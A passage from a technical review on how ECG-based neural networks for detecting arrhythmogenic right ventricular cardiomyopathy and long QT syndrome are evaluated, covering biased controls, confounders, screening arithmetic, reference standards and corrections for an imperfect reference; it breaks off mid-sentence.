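| Aufiero and colleagues | 458 carriers | 10,000 people with ECGs labelled normal | 0.89 to 0.92, depending on the gene |
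| Doldi and colleagues | 124 carriers | 161 internal medicine patients | 0.97 |

The highest score comes from the controls who differ most from the cases, and the lowest comes from a group of high-risk patients and gene-negative controls. Since the networks and the hospitals differ too, the table alone cannot prove a spectrum effect. The two Canadian results are better evidence, because they come from the same network. Its AUROC was 0.93 at the first four centres and 0.81 in Montreal. The mix of patients could explain the drop, but so could differences between hospitals, and the published summary does not separate them. The QTc interval alone scored 0.74 in Montreal, so the network still added something. (The review *Artificial Intelligence in Sports Cardiology* wrongly gives that 0.74 as the network's own score.)

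Bos and colleagues chose demanding controls, since a doctor had suspected LQTS in every one of them. Leone, O'Sullivan and Bravo-Jaimes (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Electrocardiography*, give the AUROC as 0.900 overall and 0.863 among people with a normal resting QTc, and note that all the data came from one centre. The second score is impressive, but QTc helps identify LQTS even within the normal range. TCTMD's *Machine Learning 'Sniffs' Out Long QT Otherwise Unseen on ECG* reports that QTc alone scored 0.74 in people with a QTc below 450 milliseconds. Carriers in that group tend to have a QTc of 440 rather than 400, and the clinic's doctors presumably considered this when deciding whom to clear. Ackerman told TCTMD that the patients, all of whom had come in for evaluation, do not reflect the general population that a screening programme would test.

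The Amsterdam controls were much easier to tell apart from patients. Only one of the 10,000 had a prolonged QTc, because they all had ECGs that the software labelled "normal", which excluded nearly everyone with a prolonged QTc. Aufiero and colleagues report that their network, trained on one ECG per patient, detected 79% of carriers of long QT syndrome type 1 (LQT1), compared with 51% for a prolonged QTc. But the network's specificity was 96%, so it also flagged about 400 of the controls, while the QTc rule flagged one. A fair comparison would set both methods to the same specificity and use controls who were not selected for normal ECGs.

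Among patients with LQTS, the spectrum effect seems milder for the neural networks than for the Schwartz score. The Amsterdam network gave a confident positive result for 87% of carriers with a prolonged QTc and 71% of those with a normal one. The Canadian network's sensitivity was 90% overall and 78% in patients with a normal or borderline QTc, although the confidence interval for the second figure is 53% to 95%. These results support the claim that the ECG contains signs of LQTS other than the length of the QT interval.

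### Controls who never had the test

Doldi and colleagues note as a limitation that none of their controls had a gene test. This hardly matters in their study, because at a prevalence of 1 in 2,000, the chance that even one of 161 random patients has LQTS is about 8%. Aufiero and colleagues make the same calculation and expect five carriers among their 10,000 controls. Haq and colleagues' 1,256 controls probably include nobody with undiagnosed ARVC.

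Undiagnosed carriers among the controls are a greater problem in specialist clinics and families, where the disease is common. If a tenth of the controls in a referral clinic are undiagnosed carriers whose ECGs resemble those of the diagnosed carriers, the model does no better than chance on a tenth of the comparisons, and a true AUROC of 0.90 is measured as 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86. If doctors instead cleared these carriers because their ECGs looked normal, the model will probably make the same mistake, and its sensitivity will look higher than it is.

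The Mayo Clinic's archive shows that unverified controls can affect one measure much more than another. *Deep Neural Network Analysis of the 12-Lead Electrocardiogram* (2025) describes a model for the harder task of telling congenital LQTS from QT prolongation with other causes. The cases were 808 patients with a confirmed variant and at least one very long QTc. The controls came from 361,069 other patients who had also had a very long QTc but who the researchers presumed did not have LQTS. The model's AUROC was 0.896, with a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 87%.

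If applied to all 361,877 people, the model would flag about 620 known carriers and 47,000 presumed non-carriers, so about 1.3% of its positive results would be right. But some of the 47,000 may have undiagnosed LQTS. The share with a suspect variant in Nauffal and colleagues' population study was 3.4%. If the same share of the Mayo Clinic controls had LQTS, about 9,500 of the flagged controls would be real cases, 21% of positive results would be right, and the specificity would be 89% instead of 87%. The 3.4% figure is probably too high, since hospital patients have many other reasons for a long QT interval and not every suspect variant causes disease. Incomplete verification therefore barely affects the specificity here, but it leaves the share of positive results that are right uncertain by a factor of up to 16.

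### Clues other than the disease

A network uses any difference between cases and controls that helps it predict the label, whether or not the disease causes the difference. Doldi and colleagues tested for this in a study whose controls had a mean age of 60 and whose LQTS patients had a mean age of 38. Men supplied 58% of the control ECGs and 29% of the LQTS ECGs. More than half of the controls had high blood pressure, compared with 2% of the LQTS patients.

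The team first trained a simple classifier on age, sex and QTc, without the ECG recording, and it reached an AUROC of 0.90. They then built a subset that paired each LQTS recording with a control recording matched for age (within two years) and QTc (within 10 milliseconds). On these 58 pairs, the simple classifier's AUROC fell to 0.56, little better than guessing. The best network's AUROC stayed at 0.97, so age and QTc do not explain its performance.

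The matched groups still differed in health. Among the matched controls, 17% had heart muscle damaged by blocked arteries and 38% had high blood pressure, compared with 0% and 6% of the LQTS patients. The controls' hearts also pumped out a smaller share of their blood per beat (54% against 64%). The network may partly have learned to recognise ordinary heart disease and to call everyone else LQTS. Testing it on healthy young controls would show whether it had, because it would then label many of them LQTS.

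A model may also tell patients from controls by the drugs they take. In *Long QT syndrome* (2024), a study of 946 patients, 94% took beta-blockers, which slow the heart and reduce the risk of arrhythmia. People whom a clinic has cleared usually have no reason to take them. Networks can learn to recognise a drug from the ECG, as *Deep learning analysis of ECG for risk prediction of drug-induced arrhythmias* showed for sotalol. Unlike ordinary beta-blockers, however, sotalol also blocks one of the potassium channels that are faulty in LQTS and lengthens the QT interval. It is unknown whether published LQTS models rely on the effects of ordinary beta-blockers, and neither Aufiero and colleagues nor Doldi and colleagues compare treated with untreated patients. Drug use is probably least informative in Münster, where many of the controls had conditions that doctors treat with beta-blockers. Researchers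 could test whether models rely on it with ECGs recorded before treatment began.

Patients with inherited arrhythmias may be more likely than others to have a pacemaker, and paced beats have a distinctive wide QRS complex, so a model might partly detect pacing rather than the disease. In the Mayo Clinic study of prolonged QT intervals, the AUROC stayed close to 0.9 after the researchers excluded patients with pacemakers or wide QRS complexes. Sigfstead and colleagues do not mention such an exclusion for ARVC. The mean QRS duration in their ARVC patients was 113 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 32.5, so some of the complexes were very wide. Either advanced ARVC or pacing could explain this, and rerunning the analysis without paced recordings would show how much pacing affects the score.

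The Amsterdam network unexpectedly relied on the start of the QRS complex rather than the T wave. Aufiero and colleagues found this with a method that marks the parts of the recording that most influence the output. QRS complexes in lead I were also 0.17 to 0.25 millivolts smaller in carriers than in controls. As far as anyone knows, the faulty potassium channels in the two most common types of LQTS delay recovery and do not affect the QRS complex.

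Aufiero and colleagues suggest that the impulse may spread differently in carriers. They also list other causes of small QRS complexes, including obesity and lung disease, but had no record of the controls' body weight or medical history. The selection of controls may also have contributed. ECG software often labels very small complexes abnormal, which would have excluded people with them from the controls but not from the carriers. The network still reached AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.89 at a second hospital, in Leuven, so a quirk of the Amsterdam recordings is an unlikely explanation. However, the Leuven team chose its controls in the same way, so any difference caused by the selection would have appeared there too.

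Hospitals differ in their ECG machines, filters and electrode placement. If one centre contributes many ARVC patients and another contributes many controls, a network can learn to recognise the centre. The usual safeguard is to test on a centre whose data were not used in training, as Jiang and colleagues did. Sigfstead and colleagues decided against this because some test sets would have been too small, some patients had ECGs at several centres, and they wanted to keep recording differences between sites from confounding the analysis of individual leads. The last reason seems to favour holding out a centre, since a random split puts every site's recording style into both the training and the test data.

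Sigfstead and colleagues hid groups of leads and measured how much the AUROC fell, to support their claim that their network uses real signs of disease. Hiding V1 to V3 lowered the AUROC by 4.5% for ARVC and 2.7% for LQTS, which fits the location of ARVC. But they ran this test on the weaker network trained from scratch, not the one that scored 0.999. Without V1 to V3, the weaker network still ranked ARVC patients with an AUROC of about 0.90, so most of its performance didn't depend on those leads. A pacemaker or a site's filter settings would leave traces in every lead, so hiding a few leads would not show whether the network relied on those traces.

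Family resemblance can also inflate a score. If a network trains on a mother's ECG and is tested on her son's, it may recognise family traits unrelated to the disease. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Cardiovascular Genetics* therefore recommends keeping relatives together in either the training or the test data. All the studies that describe their split divided the data by patient, which can still put relatives in both sets. Aufiero and colleagues' Leuven result is reassuring because the most common variants in Leuven differed from those in Amsterdam. However, both groups were mostly of European ancestry, and *The diagnostic value of electrocardiogram-based machine learning in long QT syndrome*, a meta-analysis, notes that many LQTS models come from similar populations.

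### What screening would mean

Sigfstead and colleagues suggest using their models to screen athletes and to help emergency and primary care doctors. Almost nobody in those settings has ARVC. At a prevalence of 1 in 5,000, the lower end of the usual range, 200 people in a million have the disease. A test with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would find 180 of them, but it would also wrongly flag 9,998 people without the disease.

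| Sensitivity / specificity | True positives | Missed | False positives | Share of positives that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 99% | 180 | 20 | 9,998 | 1.8% |
| 77.3% / 62.9% (Haq and colleagues) | 155 | 45 | about 371,000 | 0.04% |
| 96.1% / 98.3% (Sigfstead and colleagues) | 192 | 8 | about 17,000 | 1.1% |
| 90% / 99.98% | 180 | 20 | 200 | 47% |

Specificity has to reach about 99.98% before half of the positive results are correct. Researchers would need to test about 15,000 controls with no false positives to show that a model is this specific. The Canadian test set had 118 control recordings.

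At Kreimer and colleagues' upper figure of 1 in 2,000, there would be 450 true positives and about as many false positives as before. A full work-up would remove most of the false positives, but not all. At the lower prevalence, if the 2010 criteria misdiagnose people without ARVC as often as they did in Bosman and colleagues' referred patients (10 of 341), 293 of the 9,998 people flagged by mistake would be diagnosed with ARVC, compared with about 161 of the 180 correctly flagged. The number of misdiagnoses could be higher, because the model selects people whose ECGs look like ARVC, and ECG findings count towards the diagnosis. Some of the misdiagnosed people would receive defibrillators they don't need, as 33 of Sampognaro and colleagues' patients did.

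The 90% sensitivity is also optimistic, since screening would include more people in the early stages than a specialist clinic sees. It is less clear how much harm the missed cases would suffer. *Prevalence spectrum and outcomes in patients with nonpenetrant long QT syndrome* (2026) followed 57 carriers of the two most common types who had neither symptoms nor an abnormal ECG. None developed symptoms over an average of seven years, although 32 were taking beta-blockers when last seen. Carriers whom an ECG model misses may therefore be at low risk as long as they avoid drugs that prolong the QT interval, but those who don't know they carry the variant have no reason to avoid these drugs.

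A positive result is much more likely to be correct in affected families. Among 1,000 first-degree relatives of known LQTS carriers, about 500 carry the variant, and the test with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would produce 450 true positives and five false positives. In most such families, though, a gene test for the known variant is more reliable.

Hospitals have already tried this kind of screening for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle that is much more common than ARVC. Cleveland Clinic's *AI-Enhanced ECG Analysis Shows Strong Accuracy in Detecting Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy* describes a model that read the ECGs of 45,873 patients and flagged 1,265. Doctors already knew that 511 of these had the disease. Of the other 754, 63 received a new diagnosis and 691 turned out to have something else, or about 11 false alarms for each new diagnosis.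 The report gives the model's sensitivity as 100% at its lowest threshold "based on the study design", presumably because the researchers looked for the disease only in patients above that threshold. If so, nobody knows how many patients below it have the disease.

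## Other sources of truth: expert panels, genes, tissue and follow-up

Instead of scoring a model against published criteria, researchers can ask a panel of experts for diagnoses, sequence patients' genes, examine heart tissue or follow patients to see who has an arrhythmia. A panel judges whether someone has the disease now, while a gene test finds carriers, many of whom never fall ill. Examining tissue shows scarring, and follow-up identifies the patients who come to harm. A model can therefore do well against one source and badly against another.

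### Expert panels

In a panel diagnosis, two or more experts review several test results for each patient and agree on a diagnosis. The researchers choose the target condition, which is usually the presence of disease at the time of the work-up. Unlike a points table, a panel can weigh findings in context, for example by discounting an inverted T wave in a patient with a thickened right ventricle or counting a scar that the criteria leave out.

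Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues reviewed 318 studies published between 2012 and 2022 in *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies*. In 33%, the experts voted independently and a rule such as a majority vote combined their answers. In 27%, the panel discussed every patient. In another 11%, the experts voted first and discussed only the patients they disagreed about, and in 8% an extra expert broke ties. The other 21% did not explain their method.

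Independent votes reduce chance errors. If three experts each classify 85% of patients correctly and make unrelated mistakes, their majority vote is correct for about 94%. Experts who learned the disease from the same criteria will share some mistakes, so the gain is smaller in practice. Discussion lets one expert point out a detail that the others missed, but it also lets a confident expert sway the others. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues reviewed 81 earlier studies in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (2013) and found no good evidence that either independent voting or discussion is better. Nearly half of the panels whose size they could establish had only two members, so a majority vote could not settle a disagreement.

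Agreement statistics measure how repeatable the diagnoses are. Suppose two cardiologists each diagnose ARVC in 16 of 100 referred patients and agree on 90 of the 100. They would agree on about 73 by chance, so Cohen's kappa is (90 − 73) / (100 − 73), or 0.63. Although they agree on 90% of patients overall, they agree on only 11 of the 21 whom at least one of them diagnosed with ARVC. Bertens and colleagues found a kappa or a percentage agreement in just 17 of the 81 studies.

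Some researchers drop the patients on whom the panel disagrees. Kellerhuis and colleagues advise strongly against this because it removes the hardest cases and makes the model look too accurate. Asking each expert how likely the disease is would be better, but only about 5% of their studies did so. Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues (2018), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2018*, describe a simulation in which panels have to answer yes or no, and warn that this can bias the measured accuracy. For example, if a panel considers ARVC 70% likely in each of ten patients, a forced answer produces ten cases, of whom about three don't have the disease. An analysis could instead count each patient as 0.7 of a case and 0.3 of a control. This works only if about 70% of the patients given that estimate have the disease.

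A panel that sees the ECG brings the circularity back. Kellerhuis and colleagues recommend withholding the result of the test under evaluation from the panel as a rule, but the panel saw it in 18% of the studies they reviewed. The Dutch panel that reviewed gene-negative patients for Hoogendoorn and colleagues had all the clinical data, so its verdicts could not serve as an independent test of an ECG model. As a compromise, a panel can give one verdict before it sees the result of the test under evaluation and another afterwards, but only two of the 81 studies in the older review did this.

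Readers often can't tell which of these methods a study used, since 83% of the studies that Bertens and colleagues reviewed left out key information about the panel. In *The LEADING guideline*, Eijsbroek, Kjell and colleagues (2025) offer a checklist of 20 items, including whether the experts had access to the test under evaluation. They applied it to 30 published studies, which left out a third of the items on average.

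### Gene variants

A gene test needs only a blood sample, and for both ARVC and LQTS the target condition is carrying a disease-causing variant. Laboratories use rules that the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics published in 2015 to classify each variant as pathogenic, likely pathogenic, of uncertain significance, likely benign or benign. They consider how common the variant is in the population, whether it is inherited along with the disease in families, how it affects the protein in experiments, what computer programs predict, and whether the patient's illness fits the gene.

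A genetic label can depend on the ECG. Westphal, Burkard and colleagues (2020), in *Reclassification of genetic variants in children with long QT syndrome*, found three variants that would be classified as likely pathogenic if the child's T waves had the shape typical of the affected gene, and as uncertain if they did not.

A variant can only be a good label if its gene causes the disease. The Clinical Genome Resource, a programme funded by the US National Institutes of Health, scores the published evidence for each gene, and expert panels then make the final decision. A gene needs 12 to 18 points to be rated "strong", and its rating becomes "definitive" once other research has replicated the evidence.

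| | ARVC | LQTS |
|---|---|---|
| Genes reviewed | 26 | 17 |
| Definitive evidence | *PKP2*, *DSP*, *DSG2*, *DSC2*, *JUP*, *TMEM43* | *KCNQ1*, *KCNH2*, *SCN5A* |
| Definitive or strong, but for unusual forms | | *CALM1*, *CALM2*, *CALM3*, *TRDN* |
| Moderate evidence | *DES*, *PLN* | *CACNA1C* |
| Limited, disputed, refuted or no evidence | 18 genes | 9 genes |

*International Evidence Based Reappraisal of Genes Associated With Arrhythmogenic Right Ventricular Cardiomyopathy* (James, Jongbloed and colleagues, 2021) is the source of the ARVC verdicts. Two teams scored each gene independently and reached the same preliminary class every time. The panel rejected *RYR2* as an ARVC gene. It traced the claim to three publications from one research group, whose patients had catecholaminergic polymorphic ventricular tachycardia, a different inherited disease in which exercise or stress triggers dangerous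 rhythms. An old dataset that labels *RYR2* carriers as having ARVC is therefore wrong about them. Such errors are probably rare, because 450 of the 462 disease-causing ARVC variants in a public database were in the five desmosomal genes.

The LQTS verdicts come from Adler, Novelli and colleagues (2020), in *An International, Multicentered, Evidence-Based Reappraisal of Genes*. One rejected variant, in *KCNJ5*, occurs in about 1 in 200 people of East Asian descent. If it caused LQTS in 40% of carriers, it would give the syndrome to 1 in 500 people in that population, four times the usual estimate for all causes together. The doubtful genes were still included in 83% to 100% of the commercial LQTS panels that Adler and colleagues examined.

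Neither review is fully independent of the clinical criteria. James and colleagues defined ARVC by the 2010 criteria. Adler and colleagues assumed that the original studies, which used measures such as QTc and the Schwartz score, had diagnosed LQTS correctly.

### When a variant changes class

Laboratories revise their variant classifications as evidence accumulates. Costa, Medeiros-Domingo and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Genetic Variant Reassessment on the Diagnosis*, rechecked 80 variants in 79 patients from a Zurich ARVC registry. They reclassified 47 variants (59%), and eight patients lost their definite diagnosis. Only one of the 12 *PKP2* variants changed class, compared with about two-thirds of the others, so a label based on a *PKP2* variant is much more reliable than one based on a variant in a rarer gene.

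Westphal and colleagues downgraded 12 of 84 variants found in children with LQTS from disease-causing to uncertain. In *The importance of variant reinterpretation in inherited cardiovascular diseases*, which covers 1,425 variants from patients with various inherited heart conditions, the number classified as pathogenic or likely pathogenic fell from 289 to 158 after rechecking. By contrast, *Clinical impact of rare variants associated with inherited channelopathies* reports that all 11 disease-causing LQTS variants in one cohort kept that classification for five years.

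Part of this spread arises because many older classifications predate the 2015 rules. But in *Rare Variants Associated with Arrhythmogenic Cardiomyopathy* (Vallverdú-Prats, Alcalde and colleagues, 2021), 12 of the 39 variants changed class in five years even though laboratories had used those rules from the start. The main reason was new data on how common the variants are. Most changes removed uncertainty, but two of the seven likely pathogenic variants became uncertain. The study recommends rechecking classifications at least every five years, and a dataset should record the date of the last check.

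Reclassification can change a model's score because it does not affect patients at random. The children whose variants Westphal and colleagues downgraded had a median maximum QTc of 470 milliseconds, compared with 510 for the others, and lower Schwartz scores. If a model detected 90 of the 108 children whose variants kept their class and six of the 18 whose variants did not, its sensitivity would be 76% before the recheck and 83% after it. The 18 children should be excluded from the analysis, since an uncertain variant does not make someone a control.

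### What a model learns from genotype

A model trained on genotype learns to detect carriers, but some carriers have no disease that an ECG can detect, which limits how well any model can do. Suppose 40% of carriers in ARVC families have visible disease, which is within the usual estimates for relatives, and the ECGs of the rest look exactly like those of non-carriers. A model that recognised every visible case would then have an AUROC of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70. Bourfiss and colleagues found a diagnosis in 1.2% of ARVC carriers in the UK Biobank, and the same calculation with that figure gives 0.51.

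The UK Biobank ECGs are also discouraging. Bourfiss and colleagues compared ECG measurements from 231 undiagnosed carriers of variants for ARVC or two other cardiomyopathies with those of controls and found no significant differences. A network might still find signs that standard measurements miss. In LQTS it probably does, since the Amsterdam network of Aufiero and colleagues recognised 71% of carriers with a normal QTc.

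The limit also depends on who is in the study. According to *Arrhythmogenic Cardiomyopathy*, a review of genotype-based diagnosis, being male, exercising and having more than one variant all make disease more likely in ARVC carriers. A model would therefore appear to perform better in male athletes who carry a variant than in sedentary female carriers.

A negative gene test is harder to use as a label. About a third of ARVC patients have no known variant, as do up to 25% of LQTS patients (Wilde, Amin and Postema, 2021, *Diagnosis, management and therapeutic strategies for congenital long QT syndrome*). If researchers count gene-negative patients as controls, they will mislabel many of them. The Dutch panel judged that 20 of its 37 gene-negative patients did have ARVC. If researchers count them as cases, they are relying on the clinical criteria again. Leaving them out avoids both problems,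 but the results may then not apply to them. In the Dutch registry, 92% of gene-negative patients were men, compared with 66% of carriers.

A reasonable compromise is to compare carriers with relatives who tested negative for the family's known variant, since these relatives are the most reliable controls available, and to report the model's scores for gene-negative patients separately.

### Tissue

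Corrado and colleagues define arrhythmogenic cardiomyopathy as the replacement of ventricular muscle by fibrous or fibrofatty scar. A pathologist who finds that scar under a microscope is therefore seeing the disease itself, though not necessarily an inherited form. The tissue can come from a biopsy, a heart removed at transplant or an autopsy.

A normal sample from a living patient is much weaker evidence. In the Dutch registry, tissue was available for 44 carriers who had definite ARVC and had survived a sustained ventricular tachycardia or a similar event. Nine met the 2010 major tissue criterion and seven met the minor one. The other 28 (64%) almost certainly had the disease but met neither criterion, probably because the samples missed the patchy damage.

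Examining whole hearts solves the sampling problem, but the hearts come from unrepresentative patients. Transplant patients have end-stage disease, and their ECGs are probably among the easiest to recognise, so a model tested on them would look more sensitive than it is in a clinic. Autopsies can reveal early disease in people who died suddenly, but many of them never had an ECG. Controls are also scarce because surgeons don't remove healthy hearts. Researchers sometimes label patients who have died by autopsy and the rest by expert panel, so the sickest patients get the most reliable labels.

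Tissue is still useful as a small additional check on an ARVC model. A model that misses several people whose heart tissue showed extensive scarring is flawed, however well it scores against the diagnostic criteria.

Tissue cannot confirm LQTS, because the disease leaves no scar for a pathologist to find. A laboratory can extract DNA after a sudden death, but the result is a gene label, with the weaknesses of any other gene label. Vallverdú-Prats and colleagues point out that if an uncertain variant is the only finding, nobody can determine the cause of death.

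### Follow-up

When follow-up provides the labels, a model predicts who will have a dangerous arrhythmia rather than who has the disease. Doctors need that prediction when they decide whether to implant a defibrillator, and the labels depend much less on how anyone reads the diagnostic criteria. Hoogendoorn and colleagues counted three outcomes: a ventricular tachycardia lasting more than 30 seconds, a cardiac arrest outside hospital, and an appropriate intervention by an implanted defibrillator.

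Carrick, Gasperetti and colleagues (2024), in *A novel tool for arrhythmic risk stratification in desmoplakin gene variant carriers*, tested a model of inherited arrhythmia in this way. They followed 471 people with a disease-causing desmoplakin variant and no earlier sustained arrhythmia for a median of four years, during which 71 had their first. The team built the model on 385 of them and tested it on the other 86. It uses five inputs:

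- female sex
- earlier short runs of ventricular tachycardia
- the number of extrasystoles in 24 hours
- a left ventricle that ejects less than 50% of its blood
- a moderately or severely weak right ventricle, which raised the rate of arrhythmia sixfold

The c-statistic was 0.78 in the first group and 0.79 in the second, and the similar result in new patients is encouraging. With follow-up data, the c-statistic is the share of comparable pairs in which the person who had an arrhythmia sooner also had the higher predicted risk. The model rated 26 people in the test group as low risk, and none of them had an arrhythmia, but with so few people the true risk could still be as high as about 13%.

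This model doesn't read the ECG trace. Haq, Sigfstead, Bos, Aufiero and their colleagues scored their ARVC and LQTS networks against diagnoses or gene tests, not later arrhythmias. One obstacle to using later arrhythmias is the small number of events. At the rate in the desmoplakin study, 2.6% a year, 100 carriers followed for four years would have about ten events.

Another obstacle is censoring, which happens when someone leaves observation before having an event, perhaps because they moved away or the study ended. Suppose researchers follow 100 carriers and four have an arrhythmia in the first year. Then 36 people leave, and three of the remaining 60 have an arrhythmia in the second year. Dividing seven events by 100 people gives a two-year risk of 7%, which is too low because it counts the 36 who left as having no arrhythmia in the second year. The usual method multiplies the chances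 of getting through each year without an arrhythmia, 96/100 × 57/60 = 91.2%, which makes the risk 8.8%.

This calculation assumes that those who left had the same risk as those who stayed. It fails if, for example, the sickest patients leave to have a transplant. Deaths from other causes are a related problem, since someone who dies of cancer can no longer have a first arrhythmia. *Arrhythmic Risk in Carriers of Predicted Deleterious Rare Variants* used a statistical model that allows for such competing events. A network trained on yes-or-no labels does not, and would wrongly treat everyone who left early as a control.

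Treatment distorts the labels in a way that is harder to correct. Suppose 100 high-risk carriers would each have a 20% chance of an arrhythmia without treatment. Doctors recognise 80 of them and prescribe drugs that cut the risk to 8%. Researchers then count about ten events instead of 20. A model that correctly identified all 100 as high risk would appear to have overestimated the danger, especially for the patients who were treated most effectively.

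Implanted defibrillators inflate the count of arrhythmic events. The device records every rhythm it treats, including some that would have stopped on their own, while the same rhythm in someone without a device may go unnoticed. Doctors implant the devices in patients they already consider high risk, so a model can score well by learning how doctors judge risk.

Researchers can also use progression from possible to definite disease as the outcome, which is more common than arrhythmia in young carriers. But this label still depends on the criteria, and under the 2010 rules inverted T waves alone can make a carrier's disease definite. A model that predicts progression may therefore only be detecting an early stage of the same ECG sign. Counting progression only when a scan, a biopsy or an arrhythmia shows it would avoid most of this overlap. The recorded date of progression also depends on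 how often carriers are examined, so one scanned every year will seem to progress sooner than one scanned every five years.

### One carrier, four labels

A hypothetical 28-year-old man carries the same pathogenic *PKP2* variant as his sister, who has ARVC. His ECG, MRI scan and 24-hour recording are all normal, and he has no symptoms. Four years later, nothing has changed. An ECG model flags him as having ARVC.

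| Source | His label | How the flag counts |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Probably no disease now, but at risk | False positive |
| Gene test | Carrier | True positive |
| Tissue | None, because no doctor would take a biopsy | Not scored |
| Follow-up | No arrhythmia in four years, outcome still unknown | Not scored yet |

The panel's answer depends on how the researchers word the question. Most experts would probably say no if asked whether he has ARVC, and Corrado and colleagues would call his condition preclinical, but the same experts would say yes if asked whether he needs regular check-ups.

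His gene label is fairly secure because *PKP2* variants seldom change class. But the model adds little to it, because his family's gene test has already identified him. He and his doctor want to know whether he will fall ill and whether he should give up competitive sport, and only follow-up can test a model's answers. If his T waves invert at 40, researchers may decide that the model was right. If he takes the advice to stop competing and stays well, they will not know whether the model was wrong or the advice worked.

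If his variant were in *KCNQ1* and the family's disease were LQTS, the panel would probably give him the diagnosis even with the same normal ECG and scan, because a pathogenic variant is enough to diagnose LQTS.

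## Statistical methods that do not assume a perfect reference

Every source of labels for ARVC and LQTS is sometimes wrong or measures something other than the disease itself. Statistical methods can estimate a test's accuracy without a perfect reference, but each relies on another assumption, such as a known error rate, and gives wrong answers when that assumption is false. Researchers have used most of these methods on tests for infections in people and farm animals. Nobody seems to have applied them to a model that detects ARVC or LQTS.

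### Solving for the true accuracy

The simplest correction needs four counts and the reference's sensitivity and specificity. In the example of 1,000 referred patients, the criteria and the ECG model were both positive for 333 patients and both negative for 463. Only the criteria were positive for 117, and only the model for 87. Suppose the criteria have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%.

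They start by working out how many patients really have ARVC. The criteria diagnosed 45% of the patients, some of them wrongly, and Obradović gives the formula that allows for this:

prevalence = (share diagnosed + Sp_R − 1) / (Se_R + Sp_R − 1) = (0.45 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.40

So 400 patients have ARVC. The criteria found 360 of them, missed 40 and falsely diagnosed 90 of the other 600. If the model's errors are independent of the criteria's errors, the model flags the same share of diseased patients (Se) whether or not the criteria found them, and the same share of healthy patients (1 − Sp) whether or not the criteria cleared them. This gives one equation for the 333 flagged patients who met the criteria and one for the 87 who did not:

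360 × Se + 90 × (1 − Sp) = 333

40 × Se + 510 × (1 − Sp) = 87

The solution is a true sensitivity and specificity of 90% each, compared with an apparent sensitivity of 74% and specificity of 84%.

Sun and colleagues solve equations of this kind at every threshold of a continuous score, using the reference's predictive values as inputs. They can then calculate the AUROC from the corrected figures. Their newest version fits a smooth curve to the data, and in simulations it estimated the ROC curve more accurately than solving the equations directly. They also applied it to a malaria study. They cite a proof that the method cannot work if the predictive values are unknown or the errors are not independent.

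Correcting for an imperfect reference can make an estimate less accurate when the model's errors are not independent of the reference's. The Johns Hopkins ARVC model had an AUROC of 0.87 against the 2010 criteria. If the criteria are as accurate as in Bosman and colleagues' study (89% and 97%), a correction that assumes independent errors raises the AUROC to 0.93. But the criteria include ECG findings, so 0.87 is probably already too high, and the correction moves it further from the true value.

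If the model and the criteria share as many errors as possible in the 1,000-patient example, the equations give a sensitivity of 119%, which is impossible and so reveals the problem. With a more moderate overlap, such as when both miss the same 10 patients and falsely diagnose the same 20, the equations give a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 94%, which look reasonable but are too high.

Discrepant analysis is a shortcut that sends only the disputed cases to experts. Suppose a panel that is never wrong reviews the 204 patients on whom the model and the criteria disagree. If the errors of the model and the criteria are independent, the model then scores about 91% for both sensitivity and specificity, close to the true values. But the panel never sees the patients whom both misjudged, so if their errors overlap as much as possible, the model scores 100% on both measures. Subtil and colleagues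 note that the US regulator, the FDA, considers the method inappropriate, but they found it the best of four methods in one setting with independent errors, where it overstated sensitivity by two to five percentage points.

### A range instead of a single figure

Obradović's method doesn't require independent errors. It uses the same inputs as the correction and returns every pair of sensitivity and specificity that fits the data.

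In the example, nobody knows how the model classified the 40 patients whom the criteria missed and the 90 whom they falsely diagnosed. At best, it flagged all 40 and none of the 90. It would then have found 333 + 40 = 373 of the 400 diseased patients, a sensitivity of 93%. At worst, it flagged none of the 40 and all of the 90, and found only 333 − 90 = 243, a sensitivity of 61%. Because the model flagged 420 patients in total, each additional correct flag means one fewer false alarm, so specificity rises with sensitivity, from 70.5% to 92%. Obradović proves that no narrower range is possible without a further assumption.

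One such assumption is that the two tests have a "tendency to wrongly agree", meaning that when the reference misjudges a patient, the new test makes the same mistake at least half the time. Obradović considers this plausible for tests that use the same kind of sample. In the example, this assumption lowers the maximum sensitivity from 93% to 77%. The true value of 90% is now outside the range because the errors in this example are independent, so the assumption is false.

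Obradović corrected for infections that PCR misses and found that BinaxNOW, a rapid COVID-19 test, missed 20% to 23.9% of infections, not the apparent 15.4%. Its authorisation study included 460 people with recent symptoms. PCR, the reference, was positive in 117 of them, and the rapid test missed 18 of those. If PCR detects 90% of infections and never gives a false positive, 130 people were infected and PCR missed 13. The rapid test was positive in only five people with a negative PCR, so it found at most five of those 13. Including the 18 PCR-positive people it missed, the rapid test missed between 26 and 31 of the 130 infections.

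Assuming a tendency to wrongly agree did not change that result, but it mattered in a Wisconsin study of 877 participants without symptoms. The apparent false-negative rate was 31%, and the method gave a range of 33% to 38%. Without the assumption, the lower end would have been about 29%, so the data alone were not enough to conclude that the published figure was too low.

An ARVC study would need the same four counts at a fixed threshold, which any study that compares a model with the criteria already has. The accuracy of the criteria is harder to obtain. Obradović's method accepts a range of values, and Bosman and colleagues' 89% and 97% are a reasonable starting point, although the experts in that study may have made some of the same errors as the criteria. Accuracy figures for single findings, such as those in *Arrhythmogenic Right Ventricular Cardiomyopathy in Pediatric Patients*, do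 not help much, because converting them into a figure for the total count requires knowing how often the findings occur together.

The 90% figure for PCR came partly from people who tested negative and then positive soon afterwards. Other laboratory tests on the original samples showed which negative results had been wrong. Cardiologists could similarly follow up patients who fell short of the ARVC criteria and count how many met them later. The result would be harder to interpret, because some of these patients would have developed visible disease in the meantime. Obradović also suggests autopsies, tissue removed in surgery and response to treatment as sources of information.

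### Estimating the disease from several tests

Latent class analysis treats no test as the reference. Each patient belongs to one of two unobserved ("latent") groups, diseased or healthy, and a computer searches for the prevalence and the test accuracies that best reproduce the observed combinations of results. If the tests' errors are independent, the chance that two tests are both positive is:

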